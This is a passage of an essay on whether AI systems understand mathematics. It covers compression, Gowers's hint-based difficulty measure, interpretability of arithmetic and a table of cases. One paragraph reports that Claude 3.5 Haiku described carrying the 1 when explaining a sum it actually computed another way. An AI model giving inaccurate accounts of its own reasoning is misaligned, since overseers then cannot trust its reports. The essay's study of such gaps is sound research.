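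### Compression as a fourth sign

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proposed that comprehending something means compressing it. A theory is like a program that reproduces the data. The shorter the program is compared with the data, the better it explains them, and a program as long as the data explains nothing.

The chess endgame tables are hard to reconcile with the idea that compressing something means understanding it. They compress extremely well, because a short program can produce all of them from the rules of chess, yet nobody can say why White wins in 549 moves. The program takes months to run, and nobody can follow its calculation from the rules to the result.

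The shortened Riemann proof supports the same conclusion, since the edition written for readers is longer than the compact one. A shorter proof can be harder to understand if it leaves out what a reader needs.

In his comments on the unit-distance proof, Gowers describes a measure that avoids both problems. He asks for the shortest series of hints that would let an expert rebuild the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. As in Levin's search, each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, but this measure also depends on the expert's time and knowledge.

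For the unit-distance proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Experts might need a few more, but Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. Nobody can yet write such a list for the Riemann proof. Asking a model for one would be a good test of understanding, because the model would have to pick out the steps that matter most.

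### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network produces its answers, and they have had some success with arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examines a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented numbers as rotations, a method that works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data.

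In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the size of the total and the other working out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's explanation of how it reached a correct answer can therefore be wrong.

No comparable study of a research-level proof seems to exist. It would be useful to look for an internal signal that separates valid steps from invalid ones while the model is writing. If changing that signal changed which steps the model kept, that would be strong evidence against the truth-blind reading. It still wouldn't show that the model understood why the theorem was true. Litt points out that nobody knows what makes people good at mathematics either, so there is no agreed human mechanism to compare with the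 model's.

The table below rates the main cases. Unless an entry says otherwise, "understanding" means understanding why that particular result holds.

| Case | Present | Absent | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole's factors | Cole, of his method and the form of the factors | Everyone, of why the factors are these two numbers | – |
| A lucky guess at a factor | Number theorists, of why division settles it | The guesser | – |
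| Ramanujan's formulas | Ramanujan, of how many of them fit together | Ramanujan, of where his methods fail for primes | How well he grasped what he couldn't prove |
| The 549-move chess win | The programmers, of their method | Everyone, of why White wins | – |
| The four-colour theorem | The authors, of the plan and the test | Everyone, of why all the cases work out | – |
| Pythagorean triples | The authors, of the method and the last step | Everyone, of why the earlier numbers need their colours | Whether there is a reason to find |
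| Finite simple groups | Specialists, of their parts; a few people, of the plan | Any one person, of the whole proof | Whether a community can understand it jointly |
| The Kepler conjecture | Hales and Ferguson, of the plan | The programs that checked it | – |
| Thompson's circuit | Thompson, of the search and much of the circuit | Everyone, of how it times the wave | – |
| FunSearch's cap set | The researchers, of the question and the test | The researchers, of what a good ranking would look like | The language model |
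| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | The researchers, of how to check them | Everyone, of whether 47 would be enough | The language model |
| AlphaEvolve's hypercubes | The mathematicians, afterwards | The mathematicians, at first | The language model |
| The Ramanujan Machine's formulas | Yamamoto and others, of many of them | The program | – |
| Knot signatures | The mathematicians | The mathematicians, before they studied the network | The network |
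| The Jacobian counterexample | Mathematicians, within days | Most people who first checked it | Claude |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, of the strategy; readers, of the outline | People, of why the main estimate holds | Claude |
| Unit distances | The nine mathematicians, afterwards | The model's designers, beforehand | The model |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Specialists, afterwards | Price | GPT-5.4 Pro |
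| Aspirin before 1971 | Doctors, of when it helped | Everyone, of how it worked | – |
| DeepMind's hurricane forecasts | Forecasters, of how storms behave | People, of how the model reaches a forecast | The model |
| The eye | Biologists, long afterwards | Everything that produced it | – |
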